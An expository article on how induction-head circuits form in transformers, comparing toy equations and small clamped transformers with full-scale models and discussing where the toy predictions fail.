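# Toy models of how transformer circuits form, and where their predictions fail in full models

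## Why researchers study small models to learn how circuits form

A language model's weights start as random numbers. Training software feeds the model text, compares its prediction for each next token (a word or a piece of a word) with the actual token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, or loss. Nobody writes the procedures that the trained model uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those procedures from the weights and from the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while producing an output. In this field, a circuit is a set of model components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

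Most interpretability researchers study models after training. A smaller group studies how circuits form during training. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) likens this work to embryology, as opposed to the anatomy of a grown organism. He argues that it could improve safety, because people who know how a capability develops might catch an unwanted one while it is forming and change the training. This requires prediction, which is hard with large models because a single training run can take weeks and be very expensive. So researchers often begin with a toy model, a system simple enough to analyse fully, such as a few equations or a very small transformer trained on artificial data. They hope that their findings will hold in a full model, meaning a transformer language model of any size that trains on natural text with the usual next-token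 objective.

### Attention heads and the induction circuit

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. The running total is called the residual stream. A layer normally contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Many toy models have no MLP.

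Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. An attention head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from it, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ from every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It then gives each of those positions a weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector, and adds $W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ to $x_i$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ settle where the head reads from; $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it copies. These are separate sets of numbers, so training can get one right well before the other.

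The induction circuit, the best-studied circuit in transformers, uses two attention heads in different layers. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, B is a good guess for the next token, and the circuit produces that guess.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head reads, at every position, from the position just before. At B it reads A and writes a trace of A into B's vector. That vector now holds two things: the token is B, and the token before it was A.
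2. In a later layer, an induction head forms its query from the current token, the second A. Its keys come from the traces that the previous-token head left behind. The key at B carries A, so query and key match and the head reads from B.
3. The value at B carries the identity of B itself. The head copies it into the residual stream, which raises the score of B as the next token.

Without the traces, the query for A would most naturally match the earlier A, and copying from there would only give A again. The circuit needs two layers because the key has to depend on two neighbouring tokens, and an ordinary head in the first layer has access to only one token per position. According to Kendiukhov, a model with no attention layer can learn only which token tends to follow which, and a model with one can also learn patterns of the type "A somewhere earlier, now B, so C". Those patterns are about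 particular tokens, whereas the induction rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

### A phase change in models of many sizes

This line of work began with an observation from the AI company Anthropic. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) examined 34 transformers at successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Some were small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs. Six belonged to a "full-scale" series that ranged from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40. The researchers identified induction heads in all of these models by their behaviour. They fed each model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it read from the earlier copy of the correct next token and its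 output raised that token's score.

Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through the same change, which Olsson and colleagues called a phase change. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training (1 to 3 billion in the small models), induction heads appeared, the loss curve showed a bump, and the models became much better at in-context learning, the use of information in the input without changing the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The difference was under 0.15 nats (the natural unit of loss) before the change and about 0.4 afterwards, which means that a typical 500th token then received around one and a half times the probability of a typical 50th. Oddly, the later figure hardly varied between a two-layer model and the one with 13 billion parameters.

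How strongly induction heads explain it depends on the size of the model. For small models the evidence is causal. When the researchers deleted heads from trained models without MLPs, nearly all the in-context learning turned out to come from the induction heads. They also altered the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the position before,

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

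with $\alpha$ a trainable number and $\sigma$ a function that keeps the blend between 0 and 1. This hands a single layer what otherwise takes two. One-layer models then went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it sooner, both of which the induction account had led them to expect.

For the full-scale models, the evidence is mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues ran no deletion experiments on them and had only about 15 checkpoints for each, compared with 200 for a small model. The spacing of the checkpoints matters more than their number. The large models' checkpoints came at doubling intervals, with one at 2.15 billion tokens and the next, in most of the series, at about 4.3 billion, so only one falls inside the phase change window, compared with about forty for the small models. Each of the 34 models was also trained only once, so it is unclear how much the timing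 would shift with another random start. The researchers themselves suggested that the phase change might instead be the point when a model becomes able to chain layers together, with induction heads as one of several results.

### From equations to full models

The systems that people use to study circuit formation can be lined up by how much of a real language model they keep.

At the bottom are equations that somebody can solve. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give as a canonical case the deep linear network, a stack of matrix multiplications with nothing between them, whose training Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved in 2014. In the simplest version the network multiplies two weights, and training has to bring their product $u$ to a target $s$. If both weights start out equal and small, gradient descent in tiny steps gives

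$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u), \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(s/u_0 - 1)}{2s}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting product and $t_{1/2}$ the time at which $u$ gets halfway. The speed of growth depends on $u$ itself, so a product near zero barely moves. The loss sits on a plateau, then falls steeply, though nothing sudden has happened to the data or the learning rate. If the task has several components, those with a larger $s$ arrive first.

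This simplicity depends on the inputs being uncorrelated and the starting weights being suitably aligned with the task. Under those conditions, each component follows its own equation, independent of the others, so it emerges at the same time whether it trains alone or with them. This is not guaranteed in a transformer, where all the heads write to the same residual stream and are trained on the same loss.

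A tiny transformer trained on synthetic data has real attention, random starting weights and several heads that could each do the same job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model without MLPs on sequences of the form "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the digits for labels. The right answer is 0, the label that followed A the first time. Labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising that A goes with 0 doesn't help, and the model has to look back at the earlier label. Because the network is so small, the researchers could also clamp chosen activations, holding them at set values throughout training.

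A small language model trained on text is still small, but it learns from everything that text contains instead of a single puzzle. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models mostly on web pages and books, with about 10 per cent Python code. Such a model can lower its loss in many ways before any induction circuit exists, and in other ways afterwards. A large model has more layers, many more heads and room for mechanisms that do not fit in a small one. Experimenters have much less freedom with a large model, because training runs are long, few early checkpoints are saved, and a run can rarely be repeated.

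### Arguments over starting small

Part of the argument for starting with small models comes from physics. Simon and colleagues compare solvable networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly to learn what to look for in messier systems. They add that anyone who runs a neural network can record every weight, activation and gradient, so they see complexity as the obstacle to understanding it and propose studying simpler cases.

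Small models are also practical to experiment on. A two-layer network can finish training in minutes on one processor, so a researcher can repeat the run with dozens of random seeds and measure how much the time at which a circuit emerges depends on chance. Singh and colleagues point out that most earlier work on how circuits form examined checkpoints, which can show that two parts grew together but not that one needed the other. Researchers can test for that dependence in a small model by holding one part fixed while the rest of the network trains.

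Others argue that researchers should learn to understand small models fully before large ones. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents them as hard test cases despite their size, and argues that the field has put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much, by comparison, into partly understanding enormous ones. Full understanding of a model with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone manages it with billions. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues similarly in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that rigorous work on small models may reveal motifs that recur in bigger ones, and that a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a good deal about making an interpretable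 GPT-2. Both arguments concern finished networks, and neither establishes whether a motif that recurs in them forms the same way each time.

Days before Gao wrote, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved in the opposite direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, the team announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. It now prefers what it calls robustly useful settings, such as reasoning models or real cases of deception, and leaves out toy models and language models as small as GPT-2 Small. The team argues that these systems are so far from the frontier that researchers can easily end up explaining "weird quirks" that larger models don't share. By that standard, the smallest of Anthropic's "full-scale" models would not qualify either. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who heads the team, explained the change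 as a turn to work that researchers can check on today's models. He had been a core contributor to the induction-head study three years before.

Google DeepMind does not rule out such projects, but it holds them to a higher standard of proof. It concedes that undirected basic science may produce the largest breakthroughs, but thinks too many researchers already do it because they enjoy it. Much of this is a dispute about how to spend the next few years of research time, so someone who simply wants to know how circuits form could agree with all of it and continue the work. The worry about quirks is harder to set aside, because the studies of induction heads already contain examples of what could go wrong.

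The choice of task can affect which parts of a circuit form. Singh and colleagues note that part of the previous-token operation did not reliably appear in the experiment with labelled images, because all sequences had the same length and the model never needed that part at the label positions. Natural text does not have this regularity. The architecture can also decide which mechanism appears. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a second way to get induction behaviour, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Their own models could not do this, because they kept position information out of the residual stream. A toy model may therefore reveal little about a full model that handles position information differently.

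A toy model's single objective rewards only one skill, so no other skill competes for the same heads or lowers the loss while that skill develops. The corresponding circuit in a large model may also do more than the toy version. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed the copying test on random tokens and also tracked a sentence across its English, French and German versions. A correct account of how literal copying arises could still leave out most of what such a head does.

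Simon and colleagues advocate for theory, but they concede that each of today's nonlinear toy models captures only part of real learning and that no framework connects them. They also expect a mature theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. If that expectation is right, a small model may sometimes fail to match a large one because the small model is the unusual case.

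### Five kinds of prediction

"The toy model predicts the full model" can mean several things, because a toy model may make one kind of prediction correctly but not another. The examples below show what each kind of prediction about the induction circuit looks like, and not all of them are true.

| What the toy model predicts | An example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| That a circuit forms | Models with two or more layers develop induction heads | A two-layer model finishes training without any |
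| The shape of the loss curve | The loss stays flat, then drops suddenly | The loss falls smoothly while the heads form |
| The order of the parts | The previous-token head forms before the induction head starts to copy | Copying works first |
| The emergence time | The heads pass a stated score after 2 billion tokens | They pass it after half a billion, or ten |
| The direction of a data effect | More repetition in the text brings the heads forward | More repetition delays them or changes nothing |

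The easiest of these predictions to get right is that a circuit will form, at least when the circuit is useful and the architecture can express it. The shape of the loss curve is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because very different systems produce a plateau followed by a drop. The two-weight equation above produces one without attention. The shape also transfers imperfectly to models trained on text. The image-and-label model's loss stalls at $\log 2$, the value for assigning equal probability to the two labels in its context, because the model has nothing else to improve. In models trained on text, the loss keeps falling throughout, and the phase change is only a stretch where it falls faster.

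Predicting the order in which parts form is more demanding, because it depends on how the parts affect one another during training. This is where studying one part alone is most likely to mislead. Predicting emergence time is the most demanding, since it requires both a threshold for emergence and a unit for measuring training. In the two largest of Olsson and colleagues' models, the number of tokens per update rose partway through training, so timings measured in updates and in tokens would differ. In their small models, the learning rate was still warming up during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the phase change, so the learning-rate schedule may explain some of the timing. A prediction about the effect of data only has to give a direction, but testing it requires changing the data and training again, which makes it a better test than it first appears.

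For all five kinds, a prediction made before the training run is stronger evidence than a fit made afterwards. For example, if researchers can freely choose the starting size and time scale in the two-weight equation, its curve will pass through almost any single sudden drop, so a good fit mostly reflects their choice of constants. If they fix those constants on one run and then change the data, the equation's prediction can be wrong, so the new run tests it. Both camps value such tests. Simon and colleagues want theory to make falsifiable quantitative predictions, and Google DeepMind accepts a tested, falsifiable prediction as a sufficient check on a project whose aim is understanding. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports similar calls from several other groups.

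In an independent experiment from June 2026, a researcher trained small transformers, of at most 13 million parameters, on sequences from seven domains. The researcher expected a feature to appear in the residual stream if, and only if, the model needs it to predict the next token. For a model that predicts paths through mazes, this rule implied that the starting cell should be missing late in the path, since the next step depends only on the current cell and the goal. Before training, the researcher published a dated file predicting that a probe for the starting cell, a small classifier that tries to read that feature off the activations, would do at most 0.10 better on the trained model than on an untrained one. The actual difference was 0.15, which exceeded the predicted limit.

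The researcher then loosened the rule to allow for attention carrying input tokens forward whether or not the model needs them, and recorded two new predictions about web-server logs. One was correct. The other was that the model would not represent a running count of large responses, but the probe found this count with a margin of 0.22, even after correcting for position in the sequence. The original idea, that usefulness for predicting the next token determines what a model represents, failed on all three features that tested it across the two experiments. Earlier results on music had seemed to support the idea, but the researcher had interpreted them only after seeing them.

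## A three-factor equation for the sudden appearance of induction heads

An induction circuit helps only when the previous-token head writes its information, the induction head finds it, and the copied token reaches the output. In 2022, Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris argued that tasks that need several parts to work at once may explain many loss curves that stay flat and then drop. Singh and colleagues modeled the induction circuit by extending Jermyn and Shlegeris's equation from two vectors to three. They then checked it against their small transformer by supplying some parts of the circuit ready-made and training the rest.

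### The equation and its saddle point

The model learns three vectors, $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$, one for each part of the circuit. Their targets are $\mathbf a^*$, $\mathbf b^*$ and $\mathbf c^*$, none of them zero, and the loss is a squared error:

$$L = \frac12 \sum_{i,j,k} \left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

Each term multiplies one entry from each vector, so a perfect $\mathbf a$ does nothing for the loss while $\mathbf b$ is zero. Multiplying out the square gives

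$$L = \tfrac12 |\mathbf a^*|^2|\mathbf b^*|^2|\mathbf c^*|^2 - (\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf a^*)(\mathbf b\cdot\mathbf b^*)(\mathbf c\cdot\mathbf c^*) + \tfrac12 |\mathbf a|^2|\mathbf b|^2|\mathbf c|^2$$

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, each vector moves against its own gradient. For $\mathbf a$ this means

$$\frac{d\mathbf a}{dt} = (\mathbf b\cdot\mathbf b^*)(\mathbf c\cdot\mathbf c^*)\,\mathbf a^* - |\mathbf b|^2|\mathbf c|^2\,\mathbf a$$

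and the equations for $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ are the same with the letters exchanged. The first term pulls $\mathbf a$ towards its target. Its strength depends on how far the other two vectors have already grown along theirs: if each has covered a hundredth of the distance, the pull on $\mathbf a$ is a ten-thousandth of its full strength. The second term shrinks $\mathbf a$, and so gradually removes whatever part of the random starting vector points in a useless direction. Progress in any one vector strengthens the pull on the other two, which is why learning speeds up so much once it gets going.

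At $\mathbf a = \mathbf b = \mathbf c = \mathbf 0$ all the gradients vanish, so a model that started exactly there would never move. This point is a saddle point, meaning that the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving each vector a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way to its target lowers the loss by about $\varepsilon^3 |\mathbf a^*|^2|\mathbf b^*|^2|\mathbf c^*|^2$. The same move with the sign of $\mathbf a$ reversed raises the loss by the same amount.

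Saddle points are usually identified from the matrix of second derivatives, but here every entry is zero, so Singh and colleagues had to construct the two directions by hand. With only two vectors, the loss changes in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much larger than $\varepsilon^3$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, and the second derivatives do show a way down. The region around zero is therefore far flatter with three vectors than with two, and each further vector would make it flatter still.

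### How long the plateau lasts

To see how much this matters, let each vector be a single number with a target of 1, and start all of them at the same small value $x_0$. They then stay equal, and with $N$ factors their common value $x$ obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{N-1}\left(1 - x^N\right)$$

With three factors and $x$ still small, this is close to $dx/dt = x^2$, whose solution $x = x_0/(1 - x_0 t)$ goes to infinity at $t = 1/x_0$. The neglected factor stops $x$ from passing 1, but $1/x_0$ is still close to the time the model takes to leave the plateau. From a start of $x_0 = 0.01$, that is about 100 time units.

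With two factors, the early equation is $dx/dt = x$, so $x$ grows exponentially and needs about $\ln(1/x_0) = \ln 100 = 4.6$ units of time. With one factor, the equation is $dx/dt = 1 - x$, so learning is fastest at the start and there is no plateau.

| Factors to learn, each starting at 0.01 | Time until the product reaches 10% of its target | Time until it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 2.3 |
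| Two | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Three | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about two time units in every row, so the rows differ almost entirely in the wait before it. The wait is also much more sensitive to the starting size with three factors than with two. Reducing the starting size from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens the wait from 4.6 to 6.9 units with two factors, and from 100 to 1,000 with three.

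The smaller starting product explains little of the gap. Three factors of 0.01 have a product of one millionth, compared with one ten-thousandth for two. But two factors that start at 0.001 also have a product of one millionth, and they still need only 6.9 units of time.

The two-weight equation for deep linear networks is the middle row of this table. For the general case, *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2021) proves that a product of $N$ vectors with equal starting lengths grows at a rate proportional to its own size raised to the power $2 - 2/N$. The exponent is 0 for one factor, 1 for two and 4/3 for three. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth, and a larger exponent gives the long wait and sudden rise.

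Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found the same divide between two factors and three while studying a different question. They asked how small the starting weights must be for a model to nearly finish learning a large component before a smaller one has moved much. With two factors and components of similar size, the start has to be exponentially small. With three or more, a polynomially small start is enough, which is far easier to meet in practice. (They divide the loss by a factor that depends on depth, so their time units differ from those in the table.)

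The equation can be tested by holding $\mathbf c$ at its target throughout training, which leaves the model two factors to learn and should make the plateau much shorter. If $\mathbf b$ is also held at its target, the loss should decay smoothly from the first step.

### No built-in order

The equation is symmetrical in the three vectors, which limits what it can predict about the order in which the parts of a circuit form. Taking the dot product of $\mathbf a$ with its own equation gives

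$$\frac{d|\mathbf a|^2}{dt} = 2\left[(\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf a^*)(\mathbf b\cdot\mathbf b^*)(\mathbf c\cdot\mathbf c^*) - |\mathbf a|^2|\mathbf b|^2|\mathbf c|^2\right]$$

Swapping $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so $|\mathbf a|^2$ and $|\mathbf b|^2$ grow by the same amount and their difference stays constant. Razin and colleagues prove this for any number of factors and any reasonably smooth loss.

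For example, if two numbers start at 0.01 and 0.02, their squares differ by 0.0003 both at the start and at the end, when the numbers are close to 1 and differ by less than 0.02 per cent. So when all the parts start small, they end up nearly equal.

A larger head start does produce an order. If one part's number starts at 0.1 and the other two at 0.01, that part leads until the others catch up, and the total wait falls from 100 units of time to about 30. But this order comes from the starting values, so swapping them makes a different part lead.

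Vector length can also break the symmetry, because a long random vector tends to start at a wider angle to its target. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) added a fourth vector to the equation and made it eight times as long as the others so that it would learn slowly. That is a reasonable modelling choice, but it means they set the order of learning themselves.

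In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) analyse attention-only transformers in which several circuits could solve the same in-context task. They find that the random initialization also determines which whole circuit forms, with sharp boundaries between the regions of starting values that favour each one. Their theory tracks all the components as they train together, whereas most earlier theoretical work, they note, assumes that one component trains at a time while the rest stay frozen.

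### Taking the circuit apart in a small transformer

To test the idea, Singh and colleagues needed a circuit whose parts they could supply separately. Their transformer has two layers with eight attention heads each. The standard task uses 50 classes of handwritten character, with one image per class, and five labels, which together allow 78,400 training sequences. On the plateau the model is right half the time, while guessing among all five labels would be right 20 per cent of the time. After the phase change it is right 99.99 per cent of the time. By then it also does well on new characters and on pairs of labels that never occurred together in training, so it hasn't just memorised the sequences.

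The researchers split the circuit's work into five steps:

1. A layer-1 head attends to the previous token.
2. That head copies what it finds into the current position.
3. The layer-2 head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream. This is routing, and it matters because many kinds of information share the same vector.
4. The layer-2 head matches the query to the right key.
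5. It copies the value to the output.

Of the eight layer-2 heads, they kept active only the one that learned the task fastest on its own. They trained the network repeatedly, clamping different steps each time.

To clamp step 1, the simplest case, the researchers fixed one layer-1 head to attend only to the previous token. To clamp steps 1 and 2 together, they ran the network twice on each sequence. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, they first gave the second layer A A 0 B A, in which the middle positions hold the token that came before them and the last position keeps its own token to form the query. They recorded where the layer-2 head attended. Then they gave the second layer the original sequence and made it attend in the recorded pattern, so that it read its values from the original tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the task a little easier than in an ordinary network, because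 a token and its predecessor never have to share a vector.

To supply the whole matching operation, they fixed the layer-2 head's attention on the correct label. To supply copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels in the sequence, before conversion to weights, directly as the output scores for those labels. This clamp also effectively rules out the three labels that were not in the sequence, so the network does not have to learn to ignore them.

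| What the researchers supplied | What the network had to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same as with nothing supplied |
| All of layer 1's part | Matching and copying in layer 2 | A sharper phase change, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Layer 1's part and matching | A short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 iterations |
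| Layer 1's part and copying | Matching queries to keys | Something much closer to smooth exponential decay |
| Layer 1's part and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decay |

(An "iteration" here is probably one sequence. The network trains on batches of 32, so 200,000 weight updates would take 6.4 million sequences, and a standard run has only one million.)

From these curves, Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the phase change. In subcircuit A, layer 1 attends to the previous token and copies it forward. Subcircuit B is the query-key match in the induction head, including the routing of queries and keys. Subcircuit C copies the label to the output, including the routing of values. Earlier researchers had often suspected that the first two mattered, but many had assumed that copying was easy. The main surprise was that copying the label delays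 the rest.

The pattern agrees with the equation in the cases that the researchers tried. The loss plateaued and then dropped when two subcircuits were left to learn, and it fell more or less smoothly when one was left. However, they never trained subcircuit A alone, which would have required a clamp that supplied both matching and copying while layer 1 learned. The claim that layer 1 would learn smoothly by itself is therefore an inference from the other two subcircuits. It seems plausible, but attending to the previous token and copying it forward are two operations that depend on each other.

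The equation also did not predict the number of subcircuits. Singh and colleagues state that they chose three vectors because they had found three subcircuits, and that the same mathematics could include more vectors.

A further experiment tests the analogy in a way that is harder to arrange in advance. The researchers fixed one layer-2 head at an imperfect match and left the other heads active. They measured the quality of the match as the attention on the correct label minus the attention on the wrong one, so that 70 and 30 per cent gives 0.4. In the equation, the counterpart is to hold $\mathbf a$ at its target and $\mathbf b$ at $s$ times its target. If those targets have length 1, the remaining vector obeys

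$$\frac{d\mathbf c}{dt} = s\,\mathbf c^* - s^2\,\mathbf c$$

and its error decays at a rate of $s^2$. Learning should be smooth but slow when $s$ is small, and should stop altogether at zero. A value of $-1$ should work as well as $+1$, since $\mathbf c$ can simply learn the opposite sign.

The transformer behaved much like this. As the match got worse, the loss decayed more slowly, and at zero the usual phase change returned, because the network ignored the clamped head and learned with the others. At $-1$, with all the attention on the wrong label, the loss again fell smoothly. The network had learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. Imperfect versions of this trick were less reliable across different pairs of labels, which the equation doesn't capture. Singh and colleagues suspect this unreliability is why the trick doesn't arise naturally when there are more than two labels.

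The equation is less useful for predicting timing. The researchers trained the transformer with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Tiny gradients slow Adam much less than they slow gradient flow, so the constant differences between squared lengths and the wait of $1/x_0$ do not carry over. The equation also lacks an early stage of the transformer's training, before the plateau, when the loss falls as the model learns to choose only between the two labels in the sequence. During this stage the layer-1 heads contribute directly to the output, but by the end of training they hardly do.

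### More classes delay matching, more labels delay copying

The three subcircuits are more convincing if they explain something that the researchers didn't use to find them. Singh and colleagues therefore separately increased the number of character classes and the number of labels in the data. Each increase delayed the phase change in the full network, and the two delays look alike from the loss curve alone.

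In the clamped networks, adding classes made the query-key match slower to learn but did not affect copying. Adding labels made copying much harder and left the speed of learning the match unchanged. This makes sense because distinguishing more characters requires a more precise match, and reproducing more labels requires more precise copying. When the researchers supplied only layer 1 and trained the whole induction head, both changes slowed learning, so that experiment alone would not have shown that they affect different parts of the head.

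This is good evidence for the split between matching and copying. If the researchers had divided the circuit at an arbitrary place, a change in the data would probably have slowed both parts. It supports the equation less strongly, because the equation has no term for the data and could not have predicted which part would be affected. The findings held for most of the five initializations the researchers tried, although in some the full network learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

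Singh and colleagues suggest that the result may matter when choosing a language model's vocabulary. A larger vocabulary lets a model fit more text into the same number of tokens, but it might make copying harder and so delay induction heads. They did not test this by training on text, and a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, far more than their 15 labels. A model trained on text also learns about its tokens from its other predictions, so it may not have to learn copying from scratch.

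They also point out that the isolated subcircuits learn much faster than the full circuit, so a researcher might be able to test how a change in the data affects each part without waiting for a full phase change. One iteration of clamped training takes about three times as much compute as measuring a saved checkpoint, because it needs a backward pass as well as a forward one, but total compute could still be lower if the part learns quickly enough.

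### Why progress measures show a jump

Most researchers who want to follow part of a circuit use a progress measure. They train the network normally, save checkpoints and compute how well the part works at each one. Often they also intervene on the checkpoint, for example by perfecting every other part before measuring the loss. The results can look quite different from those of clamping, even though the two methods sound almost the same.

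In the three-factor equation, the corresponding progress measure is the loss computed with $\mathbf a$ at its current value in ordinary training and $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ set to their targets. Singh and colleagues found that this loss has a plateau and a sudden drop. A second progress measure, based on the angle between $\mathbf a$ and its target, also shows a phase change. When they instead held $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ at their targets from the start and trained only $\mathbf a$, the loss decayed smoothly.

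The scalar case shows why. With three factors that start at 0.01, $a$ has reached only 0.02 after 50 time units and 0.1 after 90. Setting $b$ and $c$ to their final values at either time shows accurately how little $a$ has learned, but it doesn't make up for the slow learning before then, when $a$ had almost no gradient because $b$ and $c$ were close to zero. If $b$ and $c$ have their final values from the start, $a$ gets halfway to its own in 0.7 time units.

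The same thing happened in the transformer. The researchers took checkpoints from ordinary training, gave each one a perfect induction-head attention pattern, and measured the loss to see how well it copied. They did the same with a perfect previous-token pattern. The comparison correctly showed that copying is the quicker of the two to learn, but both curves contained a phase change. Only clamping revealed that copying is learned smoothly on its own, while some parts of the circuit other than previous-token attention still depend on one another to be learned.

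Singh and colleagues present this as an advantage of clamping, and it is one for finding out which parts interact. But the progress measure still correctly records when a part formed in joint training. A clamped run can't show that, because it supplies the other parts and ordinary training doesn't. A part that forms quickly alone may still appear late in the full network if whatever it depends on forms slowly.

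Progress measures can also detect gradual change that does not show in the loss. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. They measured the share of attention on the correct positions, which rose steadily from near 0 to near 0.8. Part of this rise happened while the loss was hardly changing.

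### Where the equation misleads

If one factor of the equation is already learned at the start, the others are learned faster. But in the transformer, Singh and colleagues found that fixing one or several layer-1 heads to attend to the previous token made little difference to the loss curve, and fixing all eight slowed learning severely.

The probable reason is that layer 1 has two functions. Three of its heads act as previous-token heads. The other five mostly supply information that the induction heads use in their values, so they belong to the copying subcircuit. The researchers showed this by removing heads from the trained network while preserving either the attention patterns or the values of layer 2. Without the three previous-token heads, accuracy stayed at 99.85 per cent when the patterns were preserved but fell to 69.87 per cent when only the values were. Without the other five,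 accuracy fell to 34.27 per cent when the patterns were preserved but stayed at 99.32 per cent when the values were.

Forcing all eight heads to attend to the previous token would therefore complete part of subcircuit A at the expense of subcircuit C. Singh and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis but did not pursue it. The removal results also hint that the two functions can interfere with each other. Removing all eight heads with the patterns preserved left accuracy at about 55 per cent, higher than removing only the five. The output of the previous-token heads may interfere with copying when the other heads are missing. The three vectors in the equation share nothing, so a change to one can affect another only through the loss.

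The second failure is that the benefit of a finished part depends on which network it came from. The researchers trained three networks from different random seeds, which determine the starting weights. They froze layer 1 from each finished network and trained a new second layer on top. This new layer always started from the first seed's initial weights. All three networks had learned the task and had working previous-token heads in layer 1, but the second layer learned much faster on top of the layer 1 from the first seed.

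Routing explains the difference. A previous-token head can write its trace in many equally good directions in the residual stream, and which one it uses depends on the initialization. The layer 1 from the matching seed had trained alongside a second layer with the same starting weights, so it would tend to write where that second layer could already read to some extent. With a layer 1 from another seed, the second layer first has to learn which direction carries the trace.

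The equation has a small version of this problem. Reversing the signs of both $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ leaves the product unchanged, so two runs can end in equally good solutions with opposite signs. An $\mathbf a$ taken from a run with the opposite signs would push the other vectors in the wrong direction at first. In a transformer, equally good solutions can differ by any rotation of the space that the heads use, not just by a change of sign. This is why Singh and colleagues clamped activations instead of transplanting trained weights. With transplanted weights, the speed of learning would have depended partly on which network the weights came from.

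The equation's symmetry also fails in the number-adding task. Gopalani and Hu froze parts of a trained network and retrained the rest from a random start. When they froze the embeddings and the query and key weights, which preserved the trained attention pattern, the plateau disappeared and the network learned much faster. Freezing the MLP, or the embeddings and output layer together, did not change the plateau. If the three factors were interchangeable, supplying any one of them would have shortened the plateau equally.

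Starting one factor close to its finished size could repair the equation, because supplying that factor would then change little. An MLP with random weights may already be good enough to build on, while a random attention pattern is not. But one would have to run the experiment first to know which factor should start near its finished size.

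## Attention heads that emerge in a different order alone and together

In most of the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues studied a single induction head with the other seven attention heads in the second layer switched off. This made the curves easier to interpret but removed any influence the heads have on one another. In ordinary training all eight are active, and all become induction heads to some degree. Training each head alone correctly predicts which one emerges first in the full network, but not which emerges second. If the heads developed independently, it would predict the whole order.

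### Eight heads for a job that one can do

Singh and colleagues number the second-layer heads from 0 to 7 and measure a head's strength by its extra attention to the correct label. In the full network, Head 3 emerged first and ended up strongest, and Head 1 was second in both order and final strength.

After training, deleting any one of the seven heads other than Head 3 left accuracy nearly unchanged, and deleting Head 3 lowered it by about one percentage point. Because this test alone could make seven of the heads look useless, the researchers also tried keeping one head and deleting the rest. Head 3 alone got 98 per cent of the sequences right, Head 1 got 77 per cent and Head 2 got 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random between the two labels in the sequence. Together, the seven heads other than Head 3 also reached about 98 per cent. When the researchers switched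 the heads back on one by one, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell with each addition.

The heads' contributions therefore add up, and the network has far more heads than it needs. The training procedure did not explicitly encourage this redundancy. For example, the researchers did not use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't rely too much on any one of them.

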